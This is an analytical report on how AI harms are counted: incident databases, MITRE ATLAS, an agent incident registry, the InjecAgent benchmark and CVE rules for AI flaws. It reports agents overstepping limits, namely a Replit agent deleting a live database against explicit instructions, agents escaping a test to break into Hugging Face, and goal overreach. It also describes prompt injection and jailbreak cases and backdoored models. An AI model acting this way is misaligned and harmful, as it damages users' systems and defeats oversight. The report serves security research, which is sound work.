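For the first problem, they have analysts write a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. For the second, they estimate harm and exposure separately. For the fourth, they compare two periods, since a bias that stays the same in both will cancel out. This helps only if the bias is stable, and the changes at AIID and AIM show that it often isn't.

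To address the third problem, they grade the quality of the evidence in four tiers. In Tier 1, an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes, gives the number directly. In Tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources. In Tier 3, where no usable figures exist, experts suggest a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts cannot agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. The final result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

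In their main example, they ask in how many conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged it, or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025. They used a language model to find matching entries in both incident databases. They then checked the AIM results by hand and removed duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern rather than one event).

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
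|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms attributed to those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Individual cases left in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
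| Share of those conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Only six of the 12 AIID entries for 2025 described individual people. Three others described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were composite stories. Two of the composite stories account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement is a poor basis for counting harmful responses, since a user may express suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that responds well.

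The estimates in the last three rows barely draw on incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots had about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI said in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to users of all chatbots throughout 2024 and 2025, which gives about 51,000 people a week in January 2024. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the responses were harmful 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

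The paper classifies the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. It calculates that harm per conversation in 2025 was 0.55 times its 2024 level, although it prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, it gives a probability of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to no clear classification, and 9.8% to "escalating" (harm per exposure rises and exposure does not fall).

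The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's results for its own models. Those results were for "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary ones. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots improved at the same rate as ChatGPT. That is a large assumption for the companion chatbots popular with teenagers, and teenagers feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. The example is better evidence that a count can mislead than that chatbots have become safer.

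The method works less well for deliberate attacks. In two further examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported, so there is no good measure of exposure. The researchers could classify a third example, fraud with cloned voices, only because they measured exposure by the population that criminals could target rather than the people they did target.

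They still consider incident databases useful as a minimum estimate of harm. For harms that are common but rarely reported, this holds even if some records are duplicates. That assumption is less safe for rare events that attract heavy coverage. For example, counting AIM's records of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 would give at least ten break-ins, when there was only one.

### What news coverage misses

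An event has to pass six stages to enter a public database, according to an appendix by Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, and keep a record. The record must then reach a person willing to report it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the events that reached each stage passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

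Security failures often go unrecorded. A company may never notice that hidden text made its assistant leak a file. If it does notice, it can fix the fault privately, and it has good commercial reasons to do so. The attack on Hugging Face became public because the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own test five days later. If both companies had kept quiet, journalists would have had much less to report, and the databases might have had nothing. Definitions exclude further cases, since AIID's editors normally leave unexploited vulnerabilities out of the incident count and do not treat every blocked attack as a near harm.

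The bias towards English-speaking countries combines with a bias towards dramatic events. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media is very likely to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring system that penalises certain neighbourhoods in a non-English-speaking country. The people affected may not be able to afford to sue, and the lender may replace the system before anyone has identified the pattern. AIM tries to represent countries fairly by ranking news outlets within each country when it chooses the three articles for a summary, but this does not help if no outlet covered the event. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat a lack of records as evidence that a country or industry has had no incidents.

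Incident counts also miss some legal disputes. AIM does not yet include court rulings or regulators' decisions, though the OECD lists adding them as a next step. Even then, it would miss cases that settle before a ruling, unless the press covers them. AIID accepts court filings, so a lawsuit can remain in the database after the parties settle, with the wrongdoing still described as alleged. A dispute settled privately before anyone sues may leave neither a filing nor a news story.

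### What companies must report

Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the laws that Mengesha and colleagues reviewed in May 2026 do little to improve public data. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't require this of businesses that use the models. The reports can lead to individual investigations, but no authority has to combine them or share them with the public. Mengesha and colleagues also consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow.

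The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after release, and a code of practice asks something similar of developers of the largest general-purpose models. Neither specifies how companies should analyse the data, so two companies could comply and still produce figures that aren't comparable.

In the United States, California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Both require only a handful of developers, those of the most advanced models, to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. As Mengesha and colleagues read the laws, neither requires the reports to be made public. A case in which agents escape from a test and break into another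 company seems to be the kind of event the laws are meant to cover, but a developer could report it to the state without the information ever reaching a public database.

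## Demonstrated attacks and attacks that caused harm

Unlike the AI Incident Database, catalogues made for security teams contain many attacks that had no victim, which changes what their counts mean.

In the accounting firm example, the attack was possible in theory as soon as the assistant could read email and send replies, because anyone could work out that it might follow an instruction hidden in an email. It would have become a *demonstrated attack* if a researcher had sent such an email to a test account and received the test invoices stored there. *Realised harm* is a consequence that a real person or organisation suffered, such as the client's payment to the thief. Some cases fall in between, such as a real attacker's failed attempt.

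Two events from the summer of 2025 show the difference between a demonstrated attack and actual harm. In June, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, though nobody documented a victim. In July, with no attacker involved, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

### How the distinction changes a ranking

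Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, catalogued 199 incidents involving AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. Of these, 72 caused harm in the wild, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, 28 came from AI developers' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The causes differ sharply between the whole catalogue and the harmful cases:

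| Main cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority (a drastic action without confirmation or limits) | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach (the agent went beyond its task) | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target (for example, the wrong database) | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard (the agent broke an explicit rule) | 8 | 7 |

A security team that ranked threats by the first column would start with prompt injection and might buy a filter that looks for planted instructions. The filter would not have helped in most of the harmful cases, because 62 of the 72 had no attacker. If the team used the second column instead, it would start by keeping live database passwords away from its agents.

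The second column is biased towards attacks that are easy to notice. People quickly notice a missing database but often miss a prompt injection, so the count of two prompt injections is a minimum. AI models also judged the causes. When another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55. Some organisations instead rank threats by expert opinion. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checks this approach against incident data.

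### How MITRE ATLAS is built

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A *tactic* is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network. ATLAS lists techniques for achieving each tactic, and each case study maps the steps of one attack to these techniques. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, CyberDefenders' guide for security analysts, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

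In one case study, Microsoft staff tested the company's defences by attacking its Azure machine learning service. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) breaks the attack into eight steps. The staff read Microsoft's publications about its models, entered the internal network with valid accounts, found the model file and its training data, and copied both. They used these to craft inputs that would make the model give wrong results. Then they reached the service through an exposed interface, tested the inputs there, and ran the attack on the live system.

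CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems", although its opening example is also an exercise by Microsoft's testers. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID, 2024) more precisely describes that year's new case studies as based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. The catalogue also contains incidents with outside attackers. In 2016, for instance, users fed coordinated abuse to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The total of 57 mixes exercises with incidents, so it is not a count of AI systems that criminals have attacked.

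Outsiders can propose techniques and case studies for ATLAS. Its website checks the format of uploaded case studies, according to a copy of the project's instructions on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. This check can find missing fields but can't establish whether a claim is true. MITRE's staff also look into incidents themselves. For the *OpenClaw Investigation*, they matched incidents that security specialists had reported with the AI agent OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques. CyberDefenders writes that every ATLAS technique rests on published research or a documented incident, which would exclude attacks that are possible only in theory.

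Since September 2025, MITRE ATLAS data has included a maturity level for techniques. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter the catalogue by maturity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents this as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

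The filter is useful for ranking, but "realized" is a weaker label than it sounds. A technique qualifies after a single incident, even one that harmed nobody, so the label does not show how often attackers use the technique or whether it has caused harm. The label also applies to the technique in general, and nobody may have tried it on the kind of product a particular company owns.

ATLAS has grown quickly. It had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. A later version, 5.4.0, had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE / ATLAS*, a summary by the compliance company LatticeFlow. Part of the growth came from a MITRE project with 16 companies, which helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. The growth therefore partly reflects more work on the catalogue, as with the vulnerability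 databases.

### A search for threats missing from ATLAS

Foundjem and colleagues tested how complete ATLAS was by comparing it with other sources. They assembled 93 threats: all 26 case studies then in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They also searched the bug reports of more than 800 machine learning software projects for known vulnerabilities.

To find the 12 incidents, the researchers searched AIID for keywords such as "attack" and got 254 results from 2018 to 2024. Only 18 involved a tactic or technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK, and 12 remained after they removed duplicates. For the research papers, they started from 14 well-known articles and used a language model to write a wider search query, which returned 4,820 articles. They drew 300 at random, and another AI system extracted attack methods from them.

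The study reports several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including stealing models through commercial language model services, extracting memorised training data, and improving a jailbreak step by step using a model's own comparisons between answers. None of the 12 incidents was an ATLAS case study.

The incident search can find missing examples but not techniques that ATLAS lacks, because the researchers kept an incident only if it matched a technique already in ATLAS or ATT&CK. The literature search could in principle find missing techniques, but some of its results seem to be new versions of existing ones. One seems to be a version of cloning a model through its public interface, which CyberDefenders uses to illustrate what an ATLAS technique is.

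The 12 incidents are also a mixed group. In several of them, AI was the attacker's tool and not the target:

- an app that spread political propaganda in India
- a drone that may have attacked fighters in Libya without human control
- fraudsters who cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million

Another is the theft of $50 million from The DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, through an error in ordinary program code. Two entries concern Tesla's driver-assistance system, one about research by Tencent's Keen Security Lab and one about three stickers that could make a car steer into the wrong lane. They appear to describe the same project, which would leave 11 distinct cases. The most relevant entries are probably the prompt injections against a Twitter bot and Microsoft's Bing Chat, because outsiders attacked AI products in public use.

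The comparison is also old. It used 26 ATLAS case studies, fewer than half the number in May 2026, so MITRE may have since filled some of the gaps.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues events and records how each became public separately from whether it harmed anyone. A search of 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' blogs, court records and the press, found 602 candidates. Software flagged possible duplicates using shared identifiers, sources, dates and similar titles, and a curator reviewed each match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

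The team required each record to have a source they could open and a supporting quotation, and set aside 52 leads that lacked either. They rated 457 records as high-confidence and 30, which rely on secondary reporting, as medium-confidence. The quotations show that somebody made each claim, but the team did not test whether the claims were true.

An event counts as realised harm only if a real party suffered a real consequence. The Copilot email attack therefore counts as demonstrated, even though a paper about it called it a "real-world exploit". Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involved realised harm, but the share depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

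| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

*Responsible disclosure* means reporting a flaw to the product's maker, usually so that the maker can fix it before the details become public. It is the largest category, with 41% of the records and about 1% of those with realised harm. In one of its two harmful cases, private code and working passwords leaked from Copilot's stored data. In the other, someone used an exposed access token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package.

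Three of the demonstrations caused harm. In one, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. The first category includes 18 attacks or attempts with no realised harm. ATLAS could label a technique "realized" because of such an attempt, but the registry would not count it as harm. The registry does count the 87 harmful safety failures, which fall outside ATLAS's definition because it requires an attacker.

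### What one security blog does to the average

Kumar and colleagues based their main analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. This excludes cases where a person acted on an AI's output, cases where the AI was only the target, and cases involving non-generative machines such as self-driving cars. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, but this share depends on which sources are included and is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures hurt someone. A single security research blog, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75 of the records, none of which involved realised harm. The share rises to 81 of 261 (31%) without that blog's records, and to 67 of 166 (40%) without those from the ten largest sources. Those ten sources supplied about half of all the records but only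 14 of the 81 harmful ones.

Conversely, if the blog had published twice as many demonstrations, the share would have fallen to 81 of 411, or 20%, with no change in the number of people harmed. This problem, *source concentration*, arises whenever a few publishers supply much of a dataset and choose their cases in a particular way. Removing those publishers does not make the figure more accurate, because the remaining sources are selective too. A newspaper, for example, is more likely to report a deleted database than a flaw that a company fixed in time.

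Source concentration also makes ordinary error margins too narrow. The standard 95% interval around the 24% figure runs from 20% to 29%, but it is calculated as if every record were independent. When the researchers repeatedly resampled by source, keeping each website's records together, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. Even the wider interval describes only the variation within their collection. Neither interval estimates how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble.

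### Why the autonomy figures show no effect

The registry seems to show that more autonomous agents do more harm. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Regrouping the published counts shows where the difference comes from:

| Level of autonomy | All records, with harm | Attacks in the wild and safety failures, with harm | Disclosures and demonstrations, with harm |
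|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval needed | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most records about assistants come from researchers who reported flaws, and these records almost never involve harm. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and failures, which nearly always involve harm. Among real attacks and failures alone, assistants caused harm in almost the same proportion of cases (six of seven) as fully autonomous agents (30 of 33).

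Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, which do not rise steadily with autonomy. Some of these figures are based on very few cases, because agents that need approval had only one or two records in each of the harmful categories.

This does not prove that autonomy is safe. If autonomous agents fail more often, they will produce more safety failures and so change the mix of records. Adjusting for the mix would then remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. To settle the question, they would need to know how many agents of each kind people use and for what tasks, or to compare agents that differ only in autonomy, and the registry doesn't have the data for either.

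### What an attack benchmark leaves out

The registry is better suited to showing what a safety test has left out. For example, Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions planted in the data they read. It pairs each of 17 tools a user might employ with each of 62 attacks, giving 1,054 test cases.

All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent are prompt injections. When the researchers matched the tools to the registry's 12 types of system, the cases fell into only three: 434 involved business assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. None tested the kind of event in the registry's 92 safety failures, where an agent does damage without any attacker, so an agent with a perfect score could still delete a live database while fixing an unrelated bug.

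InjecAgent is designed to test prompt injection, so this is a limit on how others can use the score, not an error in the benchmark. The count of three types is somewhat uncertain because InjecAgent runs on a generic test program, and the researchers had to decide which real product each tool resembled. The absence of cases without an attacker is much more certain because it follows from the benchmark's design.

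One curator made or settled all of the registry's initial labels. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful choice. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no agreement score. They marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself had acted. Depending on how one classifies these, 27% to 42% of all records in which an agent acted, generative or not, involved realised harm.

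The authors all work for the software company Anaconda and disclose that it sells security products for agents. They also use the registry to design their own tests, so they have an interest in finding gaps in other people's tests. Wang and colleagues, who work at a university, found a similar split between demonstrated attacks and actual harm. Their result is useful support, although both teams drew on public reports and probably counted many of the same cases.

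### When a demonstration is an early warning

Someone who ranks threats only by past harm will react late to new attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that attacks on AI agents deserve protective measures now because of their potential impact, even though relatively few incidents have been documented. When documented incidents are scarce, demonstrations are often the only evidence available.

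A demonstrated attack is a stronger warning if an attacker could repeat it outside the test. A successful attack on a released product with its normal settings is better evidence of this than one on a research prototype. The attacker also needs access to the system and something to gain, and the flaw must still exist. That is often doubtful after responsible disclosure, because the maker may have fixed the flaw before it became public.

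The models inside a product change too. Wang and colleagues tested whether past reports still apply by rebuilding 96 incidents offline, in 108 versions. For nearly all of these, they also built a control that lacked only the reported cause. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent had to fix a bug in a program whose tests wiped the live database. In the control, the tests used a temporary database. Five recent models wiped the live data in about half of the attempts, but never in the control.

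Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of attempts, compared with at most 1% in the controls. None of the five caused it in 51 of the 108 versions, but older or weaker models did in 23 of those 51. These 23 reflect mistakes that the newer models seem to have stopped making, though the reports still matter to companies that run older models.

Rebuilt prompt injection attacks succeeded in none of the attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but in 28% of those against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Malicious or altered tools and packages caused harm in 49% to 73% of attempts against every model. Switching to another of these models would not remove that danger, so defenders have good reason to guard against such attacks before there are many victims.

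These experiments show how a model responds to an attack, but not how often attackers will try one. A more direct test would follow a set of demonstrated attacks for several years and count the ones that criminals later used. The registry could help, since its rules allow a later attack to have a record separate from the original disclosure.

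## Which AI flaws get a vulnerability record

Researchers who demonstrate an attack on an AI product often report it to the maker. The report leads to a CVE record only if a numbering authority decides the product has a vulnerability. That decision affects what security teams can find in the NVD and other databases built on CVE.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails when someone reads data they should not see, integrity when someone makes unauthorised changes, and availability when a system stops working for its users. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

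Version 4.0 of the rules, in force since August 2024, bars numbering authorities from deciding whether to issue a record solely on the basis that a product uses AI. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) describe the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" An authority that can't decide after a reasonable effort should issue an identifier, so that people can refer to the problem when they discuss it. The CVE Program (2025) announced a revised version, 4.1.0, in May 2025.

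### Four flaws under the CVE rules

The easiest case is unsafe code in a model loader, the software that reads a model file into memory. CVE-2024-11394 describes such a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a specially made model file could run any code the attacker chose as soon as the library loaded it, without the model producing any output. The flaw is in an identifiable product whose developers can repair it.

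Prompt injection in an email assistant also fits the definition. The accounting firm's assistant broke confidentiality by sending invoices to someone who had no right to see them. A similar real case is CVE-2024-3303, listed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software projects. The record lists the affected versions and the CWE type for prompt injection.

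But the email assistant might run entirely on its maker's servers, leaving the firm nothing to update. The CVE rules allow records for such services and provide a tag for them. Under OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025), however, the company generally issues identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, not for flaws on its own servers. If the assistant's maker had the same policy, it could fix the flaw without creating a record.

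Whether a poisoned model file can get a CVE record depends on how it became harmful. The rules forbid records for general-purpose malicious code but allow them for products that someone has modified to be malicious. The ban would probably cover a model file that a criminal made purely to deliver malware. A popular model that an attacker had secretly altered could get a record, but the rules do not require one. If the file exploits a flaw in the loader, that flaw can get its own record.

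The hardest case to classify is a jailbreak of a model that has no connection to tools or other people's data. A user who downloads such a model and persuades it to write a phishing email has gained no access to anyone's system. Under the rules, evading detection should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern, and a general tendency to refuse is hardly such a claim. One could still argue that the model's refusal training is a security policy and that the jailbreak violates it. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks altogether.

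The same jailbreak could have a security impact if the model controlled a mailbox. According to CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of MITRE's description of prompt injection, the effect on integrity and access control likewise depends on how the application uses the model.

### NVIDIA's argument against records for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should almost never have a CVE record of its own. The argument has four premises:

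1. CVE records exist to track separate weaknesses that someone can fix.
2. A model that leaks training data or obeys a jailbreak is still working as designed, because it is only applying what it learned in training.
3. Such behaviour is common to all models, so a record for one of them would not help its users.
4. The fix belongs in the surrounding software, which can restrict access to the model, watch for suspicious queries and filter the output.

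NVIDIA compares these attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form. The database correctly runs the commands, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. The comparison fits the email assistant because its maker could require a person to approve each message before it leaves the firm.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a product can work as designed and still be vulnerable. Under the CVE rules, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, even though a product with them works as its maker intended.

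The prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt succeeded far more often against some models than others. A company choosing a model could use that information, but a CVE record may be the wrong place for it, because a record marks a version as affected or unaffected and has no natural field for a success rate.

The fourth premise matters most, because the CVE rules have a test for flaws that spread from one product to others. If the original product can be used securely, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own record. If it can't, a single record covers them all. NVIDIA's argument depends on developers being able to use models securely. If filters and access controls only make attacks less likely to succeed, one record for the model seems to fit the rule better.

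NVIDIA allows one exception, for models that an attacker has backdoored through their training data. Such a model might classify images correctly unless they contain a hidden trigger. The backdoor is reproducible and specific to one set of weights, so an identifier would help users avoid that file. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checks on a model's origin and integrity are often the better remedy.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues more broadly for a catalogue that would identify harmful components, including backdoored models and poisoned datasets. Conventional vulnerability sharing assumes that a patch or a settings change will fix the problem, whereas poisoning corrupts what a model has learned and can stay hidden for a long time. A user who finds a backdoored model has to replace it and needs to know exactly which copies are bad. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*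 adds that without shared identifiers, researchers describe the same poisoning method in different ways, which makes detection rules harder to write.

Both companies sell security products and would benefit from such a catalogue. Palo Alto Networks also overstates the gap when it writes that the CVE Program excludes backdoored models, since the rules permit records for products that someone has made malicious. Its case is stronger for poisoned datasets, which may not count as products. The disagreement with NVIDIA is narrower than it appears, because both sides see some value in identifying backdoored models and neither asks for a record of every jailbreak.

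### The draft playbook and the gap in CWE

The CVE Program's AI working group is trying to settle such cases. It surveyed its members on when they would issue an identifier, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The group published a blog post about this in February 2025 and then began a playbook for numbering authorities. The CVE Program (2025) expected to review a first draft on 12 May, but later minutes give the date as July.

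The CVE Board received draft guidance on unsafe model loading and prompt injection on 1 October, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The group largely agreed with NVIDIA that most problems arise in the applications that use models. The board wanted the guidance to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

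The playbook may still be unpublished. When MITRE updated its page on AI weaknesses in April 2026, it cited the February 2025 blog post for advice on AI-related CVE records and did not mention a playbook. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on a different problem, the flood of reports from people who use AI to find flaws in ordinary software.

The list of weakness types has a similar gap. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* groups only four types:

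- failure to handle inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a recognition system
- failure to check a generative model's output
- failure to neutralise harmful input to a language model's prompt, the type that covers prompt injection
- insecure settings for how a model generates its output

None of the four describes poisoned training data. MITRE admits it is still hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. "Prompt injection", for instance, names an attack. The weakness behind the stolen invoices might be that the assistant treats text in emails as instructions, that it can send mail without approval, or both. MITRE says recent research has focused on attacks or on how AI systems are built, and that work on weaknesses is at an early stage.

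### What the existing records describe

Most published records about AI software describe familiar programming errors. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. They found these by searching for keywords such as "llm", "claude" and "langchain", because the advisories have no field showing whether a language model is involved. Of the 295 advisories, 35 (12%) were for packages that had little to do with language models.

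Code injection was the most common weakness type, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (the kind of flaw in the Transformers loader) with 22 each. The researchers found no new type of coding flaw specific to language models. This is only weak evidence that no such flaws exist, because GitHub's advisories mainly cover software packages, not models, and are labeled from a list with very few AI-specific types.

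Shifat and colleagues then took a random sample of 100 advisories, leaving out the unrelated packages, and labelled them with the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications. Two people labelled each advisory separately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.76. Thirty-seven advisories received more than one label.

| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much freedom to act) | 20 |
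| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper handling of model output | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | 1 |
| Leaked system prompts | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The supply chain share is large partly because the sample came from GitHub's advisories, which are about packages that other software depends on. If the prompt injection share holds for all 260 advisories from which the researchers drew the sample, about 47 involved prompt injection. But MITRE's type for prompt injection was not among the ten most common types in the full set, so it can have appeared at most 11 times. Someone who searched by that type alone would probably miss most of the prompt injection advisories.

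Ma and colleagues asked the stricter question of how many recorded flaws involve an attack that needs the language model to do something. They started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. To avoid stray mentions, they matched the components' names against the affected-product fields in the NVD, GitHub's advisories and OSV. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 vulnerabilities.

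Five researchers read the records and traced how each attack worked. They judged that 2,772 flaws were unrelated to language models. Another 75 were in software built around language models, but an attacker could exploit them without using the model. Only 41, or 1.4% of the total, depended on the model's output or decisions. In 20 of these, the program ran code or an expression that the model had written. Seven involved database queries written by the model, and seven involved its choice or use of tools.

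CWE types do not show the model's part in such an attack. In Langroid, a framework for building AI agents, an attacker could induce an agent to write a malicious expression, which the program then ran (CVE-2025-46725). This is code injection, the same weakness type as a flaw in an ordinary website that runs whatever a visitor types into a form. The website's developer can check the visitor's input, but Langroid's developers also have to treat their own model's output as untrusted, and the weakness type does not indicate this.

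Of the 41 flaws, 51% were rated critical, a higher share than among other flaws in language model software. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gap, which is 15.5 percentage points in the abstract and 28.8 in the main text.

The 1.4% from Ma's team and the 18% from Shifat's do not conflict. Huntr's list includes general machine learning and computing tools, which add many unrelated flaws to the total. Shifat's team removed unrelated packages before sampling. Ma's team also excluded cases from the 41 if there wasn't enough evidence of the model's role. Neither figure measures how common prompt injection is in AI products, because both studies could count only flaws that already had a public record.

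### What AI companies agree to treat as flaws

The CVE rules give the numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the CVE Program must decide. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe a dispute in which a vendor did not at first consider a reported problem a vulnerability, and another authority eventually published the record. It is unclear from the minutes whether the product used AI.

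Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outside researchers. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They found no reporting channel for 36% of the companies, while 40% ran a "bug bounty" programme, which pays for valid reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. These policies generally accepted familiar security failures and often rejected complaints about what a model says:

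| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing or copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies gave several reasons for their exclusions. Google noted in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Meta objected that some results cannot be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour cannot be fixed directly. These reasons resemble NVIDIA's, but some companies disagree. Anthropic asked for reports on the safety of its models and ran a bounty for "universal" jailbreaks.

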